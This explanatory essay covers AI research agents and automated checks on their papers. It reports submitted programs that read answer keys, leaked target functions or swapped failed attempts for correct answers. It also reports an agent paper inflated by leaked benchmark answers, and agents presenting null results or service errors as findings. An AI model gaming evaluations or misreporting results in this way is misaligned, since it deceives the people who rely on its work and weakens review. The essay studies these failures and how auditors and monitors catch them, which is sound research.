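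These referees worked for the *Journal of Agent Research*, which one laboratory founded in the last week. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. When a credit outage stopped the referees, the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

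Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leaked answers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

A guest editor also turned 276 of the criticisms into scripts. When the scripts were run, about half of the major criticisms overturned a study's main conclusion, compared with a fifth of the minor ones, so the referees' ratings were informative. This does not mean that half of the 936 studies were wrong, because the 156 cases are criticisms, several of which could concern the same study, and referees had already singled out these points as doubtful. The scripts could also contain mistakes.

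The audits in which every tested claim matched its output files don't conflict with the overturned conclusions, because they only tested whether the reported numbers came from the recorded results. The factory agent's 84% would pass such an audit. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) gives the example of a program that calculates a metric correctly on the wrong part of the data and passes all its software tests. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which presents an automatic check of papers against their code, acknowledges the same limit, since the code and the paper can agree on a badly designed experiment.

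The agents were weakest at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect. In one case, an overloaded service returned thousands of errors, and agents plotted them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, describes a similar pattern in 72 student projects, where agents reliably caught problems in code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context.

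Adding reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. The review cites a study in which nine model judges from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes. This would correspond to a correlation of about 0.44 if every pair of judges were equally correlated. About two thirds of the 936 agents used Claude models. Human review is also a low baseline. In a trial at a medical journal, 221 reviewers found two of eight planted weaknesses on average, and 16% found none.

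The experiment's most widely reported result, as described in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026), is that agents did more rigorous research than people. Two Gemini models that read only the text scored 202 agent papers about two points higher for rigour, on a ten-point scale, than matched human preprints. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The preprint also reports that all 21 text-only judge set-ups in a separate test failed a basic check with scrambled text, so the scores are weak evidence of rigour.

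### Corrections within hours

In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections in total, often within hours of announcing the result. This is a rare record of agents finding their own mistakes in research that had no answer key. It measures the time from announcement to correction only for claims that an agent corrected.

The time between an error and its detection may be much longer than the recorded delay. If the factory agent had announced its 84% figure after step 20 and withdrawn it an hour later, the recorded delay would be one hour, even though the duplicate rows had been in the data since step 6.

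The record also excludes mistakes that nobody corrected, so the share of wrong claims that the agents corrected is unknown. It would be 80% if they announced 40 wrong claims and 10% if they announced 320, and the correction times would be the same either way.

Counting only corrections made before publication further shortens the measured detection times, because an agent that discovered its mistake a month after publishing would not appear among the 20. The other 42 agents may have made no mistakes, corrected their mistakes before announcing anything, or failed to notice them. A laboratory with many public corrections may therefore be careless or unusually good at checking.

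Errors in the scientific literature can last for decades. In Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, the chemist Sebastian Pios describes an AI model whose boiling point predictions kept disagreeing with a standard reference database. He assumed the model was wrong, but the original papers showed that the database was. Some of the inaccurate measurements came from studies about a century old, so a correction record that ended after a few weeks would have missed them.

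Researchers could use the public archive to get a better measurement by drawing a random sample of the first laboratory's uncorrected claims, running the code behind them and counting how many are wrong. They could then estimate what share of errors the agents had corrected after an hour, a day or a week.

### Checkers tested on known errors

Checking 936 studies by hand would take a great deal of expert time. The economists Olaf Willner and David Yanagizawa-Drott have a similar problem. Between January and April 2026, their project at the University of Zurich used AI to generate 1,000 papers on the effects of public policies. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tests whether language models can check such papers.

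The researchers' benchmark uses a codebook, CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), that defines the types of error a checker should find. Recall is the share of known errors that the checker detects. In the main test, each paper has one known error, and the researchers compared 80 combinations of model and settings.

| Date | Best recall on papers with one error |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 30% |
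| February 2026 | About 83% |
| July 2026 | 99% |

Codex 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system, achieved the 99%. An outside group measured this, whereas OpenAI's figures about its research agents are its own. The group still has some stake in the result, since its project depends on automatic checkers. The lowest price of checking with 50% recall also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision separately by having an expert judge whether the errors reported by Codex 5.5 were real. Codex 5.5 had the highest recall when they selected it, but the 99% recall came from a different system, so the two results don't describe the same checker.

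Recall also fell when a paper contained more than one error, possibly because a checker stops looking once it has found a serious problem. The test covered 18 combinations, which did not include all of the newest models. The checkers' stated confidence was too poorly calibrated to use for deciding which papers could skip human review.

Real papers often have more than one error, so it matters how well a checker performs on papers with several. Qazinform reports that in a study led by Stanford University, an AI tool found an average of 5.9 objective errors per paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. If a checker detected each of six errors independently, it would find all six in 94% of papers at 99% recall, but in only 33% at 83% recall.

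### From planted errors to natural ones

A test of recall needs a list of the errors present, and the simplest way to get one is to plant the errors. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers extracted 50 claims from an agent's report and corrupted 25 of them, using a fixed list of eight types of change. An auditing agent then received all 50 claims along with the code and other files, but had no network access. The researchers repeated this with five different samples of claims for each of three research systems.

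Half of the claims in this test were false. As with the monitors, an auditor's precision would be lower on an ordinary report with few false claims.

The team also tested whether auditing agents help people. One group of machine-learning researchers received the code and a corrupted paper and was not allowed to use AI tools. Another group also received saved stages of the research and an auditing agent for each stage. If the second group found more errors, the saved stages could be the reason, or any AI assistant might have helped as much.

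Recall may be higher on planted errors than on natural ones for several reasons. Planted errors are limited to types the researchers thought of, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim that CRED covers every error. Planting an error in a finished paper can also create a contradiction, for instance between a table and the text. A natural error made early often carries through everything after it, as the duplicate rows did, so the table, the text and the code all agree. Natural errors have also survived whatever checks the author made. If the author and the checker are the same model, the checker may miss them for the same reason the author did. AgentForesight, the monitor trained on runs in progress, did much worse on tasks where most errors were natural.

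By September 2026, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had scanned all 1,000 of their generated papers but were still analysing the results, so they had not yet reported how many contain errors. Their estimate will depend heavily on how well recall carries over. Suppose a checker flags 60% of the papers and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. The share of papers with an error is then

(0.60 − 0.20) / (recall − 0.20),

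where recall here means the share of faulty papers that the checker flags. With a recall of 99%, the estimate is 51%. If recall on natural errors is only 70%, it is 80%. To find out which is closer, experts would have to examine a random sample of the papers, including some that the checker had passed.

Some groups have used checkers on natural papers, but their results do not give a recall figure either. Qazinform describes an SAI Labs analysis of 168 papers accepted for oral presentation at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Agents extracted the main claims and reran experiments where they could. They reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of the 92 papers that had at least five testable claims. A reproduction may fail because the claim is wrong, or because the agent lacked data or made a mistake.

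In a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to the same conference, 35% said that a Google tool had found errors in their manuscripts. Because the researchers were judging their own papers, their answers are useful evidence that the tool finds real errors. The survey cannot measure how many errors the tool missed, since the researchers would not know about those.

Automatic checkers also need access to the material behind a paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that code was released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were released for only 38%. With the code alone, a checker could discover that a program uses the wrong data, but it would have no record of experiments that an agent ran and then left out of its paper.
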